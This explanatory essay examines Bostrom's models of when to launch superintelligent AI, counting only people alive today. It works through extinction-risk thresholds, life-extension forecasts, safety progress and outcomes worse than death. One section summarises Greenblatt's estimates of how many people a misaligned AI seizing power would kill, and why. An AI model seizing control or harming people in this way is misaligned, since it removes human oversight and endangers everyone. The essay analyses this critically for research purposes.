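# How much extinction risk models of AI timing accept on behalf of people alive today

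## What the models compare and whose lives they count

Models of AI timing calculate when, if ever, people should deploy superintelligent AI, which would far surpass humans at practically every intellectual task. Such AI might kill everyone, but it might also cure the diseases of old age and give people now alive centuries more life. One family of models compares these outcomes only for people alive when the decision is made, and calculates how high the risk of extinction could be while still leaving them better off on average. The fullest treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), whose simplest case favours a launch at any risk of universal death below 97%.

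The models compare the risk of launching superintelligent AI with the deaths that will occur without it. Bostrom puts current deaths at about 170,000 a day, and on the present course almost everyone now alive will die within the coming decades. A launch is the moment when superintelligent AI goes into use at scale. In the models, a failed launch kills everyone at once, while a successful one lowers the yearly chance of dying and keeps it low. Bostrom concedes that there may be a series of advances and releases instead of a single launch, but he expects the reasoning to still apply. Allowing only two outcomes is a more serious simplification. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that AI might instead leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, which the models don't include.

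### Only the living count

A presentist model counts only the welfare of people alive at the time of the decision. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts all the future generations whose existence depends on the choice.

On the presentist count, extinction means about eight billion deaths, or 320 billion lost years of life if each person has forty years left on average. Those people will die eventually anyway, so a planner can weigh this loss against the years that ageing and disease would otherwise take from them. On the impersonal count, extinction also rules out everyone who would have lived afterwards, and their number dominates the calculation. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our own galaxy, could sustain 10^23 biological humans. Because galaxies last for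 billions of years, he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For a presentist, a delay of even one century is almost equivalent to never launching, because hardly anyone alive today would live to see the launch.

In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Bostrom gave the usual reason for leaving out future people. Any choice that changes the future significantly also changes which people will exist, for example because different sperm fertilise different eggs. The people born after an early launch would therefore be different individuals from those born after a late one. The choice makes none of them better or worse off, because otherwise they would not have existed. On a person-affecting view, an effect on which people will exist gives no general moral reason for or against an action, so these people are not counted.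 Bostrom made an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which may already be on the way to becoming particular persons.

According to a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. If only people alive today count, a 10% chance that all eight billion die is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 800 million people picked at random. The two differ sharply on an impersonal view, because the 800 million deaths leave survivors who can have descendants.

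Presentism differs from selfishness because a planner who adds up expected years of life gives a stranger on another continent the same weight as a neighbour, and also counts children already born. But the planner gives no weight to a child conceived a week after the decision, even if that child would live through the launch. Several of the paper's first readers refused to accept such a cut-off.

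### Death rates, life expectancy and catastrophe

In these models, the death rate is a person's yearly chance of dying, written m0 before launch and m1 after a successful launch. If the rate stays constant at m, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−mt). Adding up those chances over all future years gives a remaining life expectancy of 1/m. A death rate of 2.5% a year therefore gives an expectancy of 40 years, and halving the rate doubles it.

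Bostrom assumes that, without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. He takes a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 years, subtracts a median age of a little over 30, and rounds. He also holds the death rate constant, which is a cruder simplification than the rounding. It gives the right average but the wrong timing of deaths, because real death rates climb steeply with age. At a constant 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. The actual toll is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is under 0.8%. The constant rate also implies that some 8% of people now alive would still be living in a hundred years, which nobody expects without new medicine.

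The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that a launch kills everyone, and p0 is its value if the launch happened today. A quality-adjusted life-year, a measure from health economics, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is, so a year of misery counts for less than a year in full health.

For example, suppose that people have a death rate of 2.5% a year, and that a successful launch would halve it to 1.25%. They can then expect 40 more years without a launch and 80 after a successful one. If the probability of catastrophe, p, is 10%, launching gives an expected 0.9 × 80 = 72 years, compared with 40 for never launching. If p is 50%, the two options tie at 40 years. Now suppose that life after launch would also be better, so that a year today gets a weight of 0.8 and a year afterwards a weight of 1. Never launching is then worth 40 × 0.8 = 32 quality-adjusted years,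 and the options tie when p is 60%. The tie moves up because people have less to lose compared with what they might gain.

### Now or never, and now or later

The example compares launching at once with never launching. The now-or-never threshold is the highest catastrophe probability at which launching at once is better than never launching, and it is 50% in the unweighted case. But a real decision-maker can usually wait, and waiting may make the AI safer. The launch-now threshold is the highest catastrophe probability at which launching at once is better than waiting for safer AI.

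People can easily confuse the two thresholds. Suppose that p is 10% for the same population and that another year of safety work would lower it to 5%. Launching today gives 72 expected years of life. Waiting gives about one year before the launch, a 97.5% chance of being alive when it comes, and then a 95% chance of surviving it with 80 years ahead, for a total of about 75 expected years. At a 10% risk, launching today is therefore better than never launching but worse than launching next year.

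Never launching is the longest possible wait, so the launch-now threshold cannot be higher than the now-or-never threshold, and the two are equal only if waiting makes AI no safer. A planner needs only the average length of life on each path to choose between launching now and never launching, but choosing between now and next year requires knowing how many people will die during the wait. A constant death rate of 2.5% overstates the first year's deaths about threefold.

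Bostrom's 97% threshold applies when the only choice is to launch now or never, and he soon moves on to models in which launch can come later. Readers nonetheless took it as the risk he would accept. Replying to one of them under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that calling such a risk "acceptable" could, at the least, be highly misleading, since the model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions. The paper probably contributed to the misreading, because its table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

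### How the idea developed

Bostrom had described the trade-off in words more than twenty years earlier. Most of *Astronomical Waste* concerns the impersonal view, on which safety takes priority over speed almost without limit, but its last section asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. He reasoned that if no one now alive could live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He considered that loss roughly comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so such a utilitarian would see reducing extinction risk as very important, but not as the only thing that matters.

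He then dropped the assumption. Because technological forecasts have a poor record, he thought it rash to give less than, say, a 1% chance to a breakthrough in life extension within the lifetime of people then living. Even a 1% chance is worth a great deal to people who might then live for perhaps billions of subjective years, but they would benefit only if the technology arrived before they died. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe that destroys the species, and should put more emphasis on speed than a total utilitarian would. Later models have the same structure and add numbers.

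His book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned briefly to the point. An online reading group's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 27*, summarise the argument that people alive today are at risk of dying in the next century and that advanced technology may save them. The writer of the notes agreed that this probably favoured speed as things stood. But the writer argued that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through specific technologies, people who hold the person-affecting view should fear extinction again, because they would have long lives to lose and less need to gamble for them.

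The economist Charles Jones circulated a formal model, *The A.I. Dilemma*, in 2023 and published it in 2024. In it, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, so the total risk grows with use instead of coming from a single launch. Bostrom, surveying earlier work, reports that the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, and that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. He lists Jones among writers who mostly took the impersonal perspective, but one can assess the same trade-off for living people alone, since they can enjoy higher incomes and longer lives.

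Bostrom's 2026 working paper supplied the calculations that his earlier writings had left out, with tables of how long to wait at different levels of starting risk and speeds of safety research. The paper focuses on people alive today, which the mathematician Olle Häggström called very uncharacteristic of Bostrom because his earlier writing on the far future had done so much to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions.

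### Surgery or Russian roulette

In a 2023 essay, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A roulette player starts out healthy and, apart from any wager, has nothing to gain by pulling the trigger. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because it assumes a safe starting point. He instead compares the situation to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health.

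In the model, the patient's risk of dying from the untreated disease corresponds to the death rate before launch, and his risk of dying in surgery corresponds to the probability of catastrophe. He may be better off waiting if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available, just as the world may be better off waiting if safety research is making progress. His decision also depends on how much he minds risk, how much he values distant years, and how much better he would feel after a cure.

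The surgery comparison describes the choice in a presentist model better than roulette does, but it depends on counting only people alive today. A patient's death leaves the rest of the world intact, whereas a failed launch kills everyone, and that amounts to eight billion failed operations only if future people don't count. A patient also decides for himself, while a launch decides for the young and healthy as well as the dying. Bostrom replied to this last point in the comments that one can work out how a choice would affect various people's interests without taking a view on who should make it.

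Bostrom's analysis covers what he calls mundane considerations. It leaves out "arcane" ones, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation or that digital minds have moral standing, although he thinks these are important. He had also meant to include an impersonal analysis, but put it off to future work that he warned might never get done. He writes that the models do not by themselves imply any particular policy. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said of the presentist stance, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He regards it as a possible component of a more complex ethical view, or as one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly whose members represent rival moral theories.

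The text does not always keep to those limits. One critic in the same discussion objected that the sentence on roulette and surgery in its conclusion has no "if" and reads as a verdict on AI policy in general. In the PDF, Bostrom also writes that it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, where the copy posted for discussion has "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits the models better, because the result depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much longer people would live if all went well.

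## How the size of the life-extension gain sets the accepted risk

Bostrom's 97% threshold comes from a short piece of algebra, and it depends almost entirely on how long people would live if the launch went well. Without a launch, people can expect 1/m0 more years. If each of those years has a quality weight of q0, their total is q0/m0. With an immediate launch, they have a 1 − p chance of surviving, and survivors can expect q1/m1 quality-adjusted years. A failed launch contributes nothing. Launching beats never launching when

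(1 − p) × q1/m1 > q0/m0,

which is the same as

p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

The right-hand side is the now-or-never threshold. The fraction in it is life without a launch divided by life after a successful one, which equals the lowest acceptable chance of success. The main case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes 40 years of life without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, so the lowest acceptable chance of success is 2.9% and the threshold is 97.1%. In Bostrom's more modest case, AI does not affect ageing and a successful launch gives 60 years instead of 1,400. The lowest acceptable chance of success is then two in three, and the threshold falls to 33.3%.

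He also varies how good life would be after a launch:

| Quality of life after launch | Threshold if people then have 60 years left | Threshold if people then have 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

The model multiplies quality of life by length, so doubling either one halves the chance of success needed to justify a launch. This matters a lot in the modest case but hardly at all in the main one, where the required chance drops from 2.9% to 1.4%. The table doesn't include a worse life after launch. If life were half as good as today's, 60 years of it would be worth 30 present years, which is less than people already have, so launching would be a mistake even at zero risk. With 1,400 years, launching would still be worthwhile at any risk up to 94%.

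### Where the 1,400 years come from

Bostrom starts from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is about 0.05–0.08% a year. He supposes that rejuvenation medicine could lower everyone's death rate to that level and keep it there. At 0.07% a year, remaining life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Rates of 0.05% and 0.08% would give 2,000 and 1,250 years, with accepted-risk thresholds of 98% and 96.8%, so his choice within the range makes little difference to the threshold.

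Holding the death rate constant for life matters much more, because it ends ageing. A 500-year-old would be no more likely to die in a given year than a student is now. About 92% of today's 30-year-olds would reach 150, and half of the people alive at launch would still be alive 970 years later.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative because most deaths at ages 20 to 25 have external causes, and he expects that superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicides. He also leaves out more radical possibilities, such as uploading minds to computers and keeping backup copies. The figure may well be conservative about what superintelligence could eventually do, but not about how soon or how widely people would benefit. The calculation assumes a treatment that works on people who are already old, reaches all eight billion people alive, is ready on the day of the launch and keeps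 working for centuries.

One reader complained in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom could as easily have picked a million or a billion years as 1,400. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate a point about life expectancy that some opponents of AI had denied.

### Forecasts of much longer lives

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is one of the most detailed optimistic forecasts. Amodei, who trained as a biologist and runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Small numbers of gifted researchers make these discoveries, often years after they became possible, so he thinks AI could speed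 them up tenfold by supplying many more such researchers. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

Amodei's list of likely results includes a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. Subtracting a median age of about 30, as Bostrom does, leaves people 120 more years, three times the 40 they have now. The threshold is then 67%, rather than 97%. Reaching 1,400 years would require what the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey has called escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 might give people enough time to reach it, but he says there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

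Even the doubling depends on a disputed premise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that Amodei reasoned at the World Economic Forum in Davos that if doubling lifespans would ordinarily take a century, and AI can do a century's work in five to ten years, the doubling might come that soon. In his essay, he supports the claim that it would ordinarily take a century by citing the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75, but he concedes that the rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood.

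Demographers have found that this source of gains is running out. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) found that life expectancy in the best-performing countries rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast a rise 37–52% slower. Even when they doubled the expected future improvement in death rates, the gain was only 0.32 years per birth year. So few people now die young in these countries that almost all further gains have to come from old age, where progress has been slower.

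Jay Olshansky and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Nature Aging* in 2024. They argue in the abstract, which the American Federation for Aging Research reproduces, that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they also calculated that about 6% of Japanese women would reach 150 if radical life extension had already begun, and Olshansky said he hoped readers would find such scenarios ridiculous. Under Bostrom's assumption, fifteen times that share of today's 30-year-olds would reach 150.

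These studies weaken the argument from past trends, but they don't show that superintelligence would fail to extend life. Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would slow or reverse ageing. Their findings also support his assumption about how long people would live without superintelligence, since they make much longer lives less likely in that case.

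Forecasters have also set limits on lifespan too low before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports that in the 1960s, after rich countries had nearly eradicated communicable diseases, many experts thought death rates had little further to fall. Large reductions in deaths from heart disease and stroke then proved them wrong, and people have since passed several supposed upper limits. But they passed those limits by years or decades, while Bostrom's main case needs more than a thousand years.

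### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Treating diseases one at a time would extend life much less than the formula might suggest. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would give a person of 60 the risks that a person of 52 faces now, and would add a little under eight years of life. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years would rise to about 48, and the threshold would be only about 16%, compared with 50% in the earlier example, where the death rate was constant. Putting a forecast fall in death rates straight into the formula would therefore greatly overstate the risk worth taking. Bostrom avoids this error because he chooses the life expectancies first and works out the death rates from them.

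Larger gains require slowing ageing itself, which biologists can do in short-lived animals. *Inflated expectations* (2024) describes how they have extended the lives of rodents by restricting calories, and those of worms, flies and mice by altering single genes. Amodei adds that some drugs raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25–50%. In people, however, average life expectancy has risen in recent decades while maximum lifespan has not, as the biologist William Mair points out in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). *Inflated expectations* criticises private investors' high hopes for the field because the basic science of ageing is still confused.

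Several prominent researchers in the early 2000s thought that medicine could extend human life by perhaps 30%. On a life expectancy of 73, that is about 22 years, which is close to Bostrom's modest case and gives an accepted extinction risk of about 35%. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that these researchers were too cautious, because a modest success would spur further work and lead to much greater ones. Twenty years later, in *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, the longevity advocates at Fight Aging! still thought it foolish to bet against radical life extension this century, since companies are now trying to treat ageing as a medical condition. They acknowledged that none of these treatments had yet come into wide clinical use.

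### How quickly treatments could arrive

New drugs must also go through trials. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the first phase takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third. Multiplying these rates gives a 6–7% chance that a drug entering trials passes all three phases.

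Amodei thinks that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Trials of treatments with large effects go faster, and regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But vaccines protect people within weeks, and a trial of an ageing treatment that waited to see whether patients lived to 150 would take many decades. Amodei therefore suggests that the most important requirement may be reliable biological markers of ageing, which could show within a few years whether a treatment was working.

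Bostrom also treats trials as a serious obstacle, but only for AI that falls short of superintelligence. He writes that such systems are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because many medical advances need extensive trials and then more time to reach enough of the world's population. His simplest model includes no such delay for superintelligence. Even if a superintelligence could replace most trials with simulation, its treatments would still need factories, clinics and willing patients.

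AI had not yet shortened drug development much by late 2026. As of October, according to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other AI candidates had already failed, one in phase 1 trials and another in phase 2. This record is weak evidence about what superintelligence, or even the latest models, could do, because any drug nearing approval in 2026 entered trials years earlier and so came from much older software. It does show that several years can pass between the design of a good molecule and the first patient who benefits outside a trial.

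### Uncertain and delayed cures

Very long lives are consistent with the evidence, but we can't be confident that a launch would lead to them, let alone immediately. The formula can account for both doubts. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changes nothing. Survivors can then expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the threshold is still 77%.

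If the cures are certain but arrive 20 years after launch, and people keep dying at 2.5% a year until then, they live for an average of 15.7 of those 20 years. About 61% are alive at the end and have 1,400 years ahead of them. The average total is about 865 years, which gives a threshold of 95%. The other 39% die before the cures arrive, but the delay lowers the threshold by only two percentage points. Such a delay would matter much more if later years were discounted.

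The same doubts matter far more when the prize is smaller:

| What happens if the launch doesn't kill everyone | 1,400 years left | 120 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives are certain and begin at once | 97% | 67% | 33% |
| Longer lives are certain but begin after 20 years | 95% | 55% | 23% |
| A 10% chance of longer lives, beginning at once | 77% | 17% | 5% |
| A 10% chance of longer lives, beginning after 20 years | 67% | 11% | 3% |

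The middle column corresponds to Amodei's forecast of a doubled lifespan. Someone who fully accepts this forecast should tolerate a catastrophe probability of up to 67% when the only alternative is never to launch. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and expects no benefit otherwise, should tolerate up to 17%. Under the same assumptions, a 10% chance of the life extension Bostrom considers gives a threshold of 77%.

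The size of the gain dominates the result because the gain has no upper limit, while the possible loss is fixed. In the formula, the average person loses 40 years if a launch fails. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is enough to justify a 50% risk of universal death. If success brought a billion years, as the reader in the comments suggested, launching would be worthwhile with a one-in-25-million chance of success. The answer then depends mainly on how large a gain someone is willing to assume. Bostrom replied that in his fuller models, where distant or additional years count for less, launching immediately isn't best in every ordinary case, even if people could live for a billion years.

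A high average life expectancy can also hide great inequality. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the threshold would fall to about one in 80,000. If one person in ten got the treatment, however, the threshold would be 77%, the same as if everyone had a 10% chance of getting it, because the formula adds up years regardless of who receives them. The formula would therefore favour a launch at any risk of death below 77%, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk for no benefit.

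### If a failed launch leaves survivors

In the calculations so far, a failed launch kills everyone. But AI might take control without killing everyone. Bostrom writes that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence (AI whose aims conflict with ours) could therefore be "plausibly as high as 100%".

He cites, among others, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of all living people would die if misaligned AI seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of complete extinction in that case at about 25%. An AI indifferent to humans would probably kill them as a side effect of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a year and take less than a billionth of the resources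 the AI could eventually use, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough to save them. He thinks the AI would more likely than not have such a motive, either because it cares a little about people itself or because others it might trade with, such as aliens, do. The remaining deaths in his estimate come mainly from the struggle for power, in which killing people may help the AI win, and from a small chance that the AI wants to harm them.

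Greenblatt stresses that these are loose guesses. A commenter under his post thought it at most 10–15% likely that AI would care about people even a little. Even if Greenblatt is right that half of humanity would die in a takeover, Bostrom's 100% follows only if the survivors do well. If p is read as the expected share of humanity that dies, it cannot exceed 50%, far below 97%, so launching looks worthwhile even if takeover is certain. This tacitly assumes that the survivors of a takeover would gain the same 1,400 years that a successful launch would bring.

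If the survivors instead live no longer than people do now, the threshold for takeover is 98.6%, only slightly above the 97.1% for certain extinction. For the threshold to reach 100%, survivors would need an average of at least 80 more years of comparable quality, twice what people can expect today, so the AI would have to give them better medicine as well as spare them. In the modest case of 60 years, partial survival raises the threshold more, from 33% to 50%.

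Greenblatt's definition of death includes fates the word wouldn't normally cover, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they approve of it. He also notes that survivors might face outcomes as bad as death, or worse.

### Fates worse than death

If failure can be worse than death, the threshold falls, possibly by a lot. Suppose failure counts as −D instead of zero, where D is how bad it is for the average person, measured in years of good life. With 40 years at stake and L years to gain, the threshold becomes (L − 40)/(L + D). If L is 1,400 and failure is as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold is 1,360/2,800, or 49%. If only one failure in ten is that bad and the others simply kill everyone, it is 88%. If every failure is as bad as 14,000 good years are good, it is about 9%.

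If the life-extension gain is plausible, so is a loss on this scale. One commenter pointed out that medicine powerful enough to cure ageing could also inflict fates much worse than any possible now. A captive population with the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds could suffer for 1,400 years too. When the possible suffering lasts as long as the possible happiness, and each year of it is as bad as a happy year is good, the threshold stays below 50% however long people live, rather than rising towards 100% as lives get longer.

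One reader inferred that Bostrom had left out fates worse than death because they were "arcane". Another replied that they "are hardly arcane", because they happen every day. The commenter who first raised inescapable servitude thought it was a typical result of nearly succeeding at making AI safe, especially if powerful people align AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else.

Others questioned how likely this is. One wrote that slavery has usually had an economic purpose, which disappears when machines do every job better than people. The first commenter answered that the powerful also want to feel dominant, and that this desire has often led to abuse without any economic need. The sceptic then imagined a ruler who gives everyone eternal life in luxury but brainwashes them into gratitude, and judged this arguably much better than the present world of death and suffering. Greenblatt's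 definition might count the same brainwashing as death. If so, Greenblatt and the sceptic would give this future very different values in the formula, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

Servitude under human rulers also doesn't fit neatly into the model as a failure, because the AI would be doing what its owners want. Suppose that a quarter of the launches that don't kill everyone lead to servitude as bad as a good life is good. The average value of surviving a launch falls from 1,400 good years to 700, but the highest acceptable risk of universal death falls only to 94%. If 49% of those launches lead to servitude, launching is no better than never launching, even with no risk of extinction. Making AI more obedient would not by itself reduce the share that lead to servitude, and might increase it.

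## How waiting for safer AI lowers the accepted risk

The 97% threshold applies only when the choice is between launching today and never launching. In the second model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the planner can also wait for safer AI. This model adds only one quantity, the speed of safety progress.

### The timing model

Suppose the planner launches t years from now. Until then people go on dying at the rate m0, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year. Meanwhile the catastrophe probability starts at p0 and shrinks by the same proportion every year:

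p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt)

If work on safety cuts the risk by 10% a year (r = 0.105), a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two, so each year of work removes fewer percentage points than the last. Time is counted from the first day a launch is possible, and the planner knows both the starting risk, p0, and r.

Expected years of life then depend on the launch date:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt)) × 1/m1

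The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of being alive at launch by the chance that it succeeds, and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. When t is zero, the formula gives the value of launching immediately. As t grows without limit, it gives the 40 years people can expect if nobody ever launches. The now-or-never comparison covers only these two extremes, and the best launch date may lie between them.

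At the best date, a slightly longer wait neither adds to expected life nor takes away from it. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero and cancelling the common factors leaves

p0e^(−rt) × (m0 + r) = m0 − m1.

The left-hand side contains the catastrophe probability at launch, so the planner should launch when that probability has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). Solving for the date gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

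If the risk is already at or below the launch-now threshold, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), the logarithm is zero or negative and the best launch date is today.

### How far the threshold falls

With no safety progress (r = 0), the launch-now threshold is 97%, the same as the now-or-never threshold. If safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, the threshold drops to 69%. It falls to 19% at 10% a year and 3.4% at 50% a year.

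The now-or-never threshold stays at 97% however fast safety research moves, because it compares launching now with never launching and leaves out the option of waiting. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching at once gives an expected 700 years of life, compared with 40 without a launch. Waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. Launching today would therefore give the average person about 210 fewer expected years than waiting, even though the risk is well below 97%.

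The launch-now threshold equals the now-or-never threshold multiplied by m0/(m0 + r). At 10% progress that fraction is 0.19, so the option of waiting cuts the accepted risk to about a fifth of the now-or-never threshold, however long people would live after a successful launch.

| Yearly cut in risk | 60 years left after launch | 120 years left | 1,400 years left | Unlimited life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
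| None | 33% | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| 1% | 24% | 48% | 69% | 71% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 3.5% |

A large enough gain could justify almost any risk when the choice was now or never, but the option to wait for safer AI limits the risk worth accepting. Bostrom points out in an appendix that even an infinitely valuable life after launch could not raise the threshold above m0/(m0 + r), apart from an adjustment for discounting. A planner who expects a billion years of life and makes 10% safety progress a year should still wait if the risk is above 19.2%. A longer expected life increases both what people lose if the launch fails and the value of a small improvement in their chance of reaching that life.

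Doubts about the cures also matter less when launch can be delayed. In the now-or-never choice, the threshold is 97% if the cures are certain and 77% if there is a 10% chance of 1,400-year lives and otherwise no change. With the option to wait and 10% safety progress, the launch-now thresholds are 19% and 15%.

### A 20% risk and 10% yearly progress

A starting risk of 20% is only slightly above the 18.6% threshold for this rate of progress, so the best wait is short. Dividing 20% by 18.6% gives 1.074, whose natural logarithm is 0.071. Dividing that by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or 8.1 months.

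| Wait before launch | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 1,120 |
| 8.1 months | 18.6% | 98% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 88% | 1,094 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 78% | 1,023 |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 61% | 844 |

The best wait, 8.1 months, adds only about ten months to an expected 1,120 years of life, so launching at once would lose almost nothing. Waiting five years would reduce expected life by only about 2.4%, while the chance of killing everyone would fall from 18.6% to 11.8%. The numbers behind the formula don't justify a figure as precise as 8.1 months, and quite small changes in what people value would move the best launch date by years.

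One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested this by coding the model and assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case above, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away, leaving people with a life expectancy of 1,008 years. The same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years across all of Bostrom's combinations of risk and progress. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best launch date was always at least 28 years away. The calculation is crude, as the reader admitted, because it fixes the sacrifice in advance regardless of how much safety the delay adds, even where safety work makes no progress and the delay adds none.

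### When another year is worth waiting for

The same result gives a rule that a planner could apply year by year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in risk > m0(1 − p) − m1.

The term m0(1 − p) is the loss from waiting. A person who dies before the launch loses the long life that would have followed, but only if the launch would have succeeded. The small term m1 counts the year people live while they wait as a gain, worth 1/1,400 of that long life.

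At a 20% risk, the right-hand side, which is the loss from delay, is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points a year. Safety progress of 10% a year initially lowers a 20% risk by 2.1 points a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for about eight months, until the fall in risk slows to just under 2.0 points a year and the loss from delay rises to the same rate.

The fall in risk needed to justify waiting is smaller when the risk is higher, because people who die during the wait would have been less likely to survive the launch anyway. It is 1.2 percentage points at a 50% risk, 0.4 at 80% and about 0.05 at 95%. Above 97% it is negative, so the planner should wait even if the risk doesn't fall. This is why never launching is optimal in the model when the risk is 99% and safety work doesn't reduce it.

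The required fall in risk never exceeds 2.4 percentage points a year. If the risk is below 2.4%, a full year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it would remove the risk completely, because about as many people would die during the year as the delay could be expected to save. That cut-off depends on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the world's actual rate.

### The pattern of best waits

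Bostrom tabulates the best wait before launch for seven starting risks and seven rates of progress. The table below corrects one entry and omits his column for a 1% risk. At that risk, the planner should launch at once unless progress is at the fastest rate, which warrants a wait of 1.7 months.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
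| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | At once | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

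For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% of its current level each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years, mistakenly repeating its entry for an 80% risk. The reader who coded the model noticed the error. The risk takes 17.1 years to fall from 95% to 80% and another 14.3 to reach the launch threshold of 69%, so the correct wait is 31.4 years. A planner who followed the printed figure would launch at a risk of 82%.

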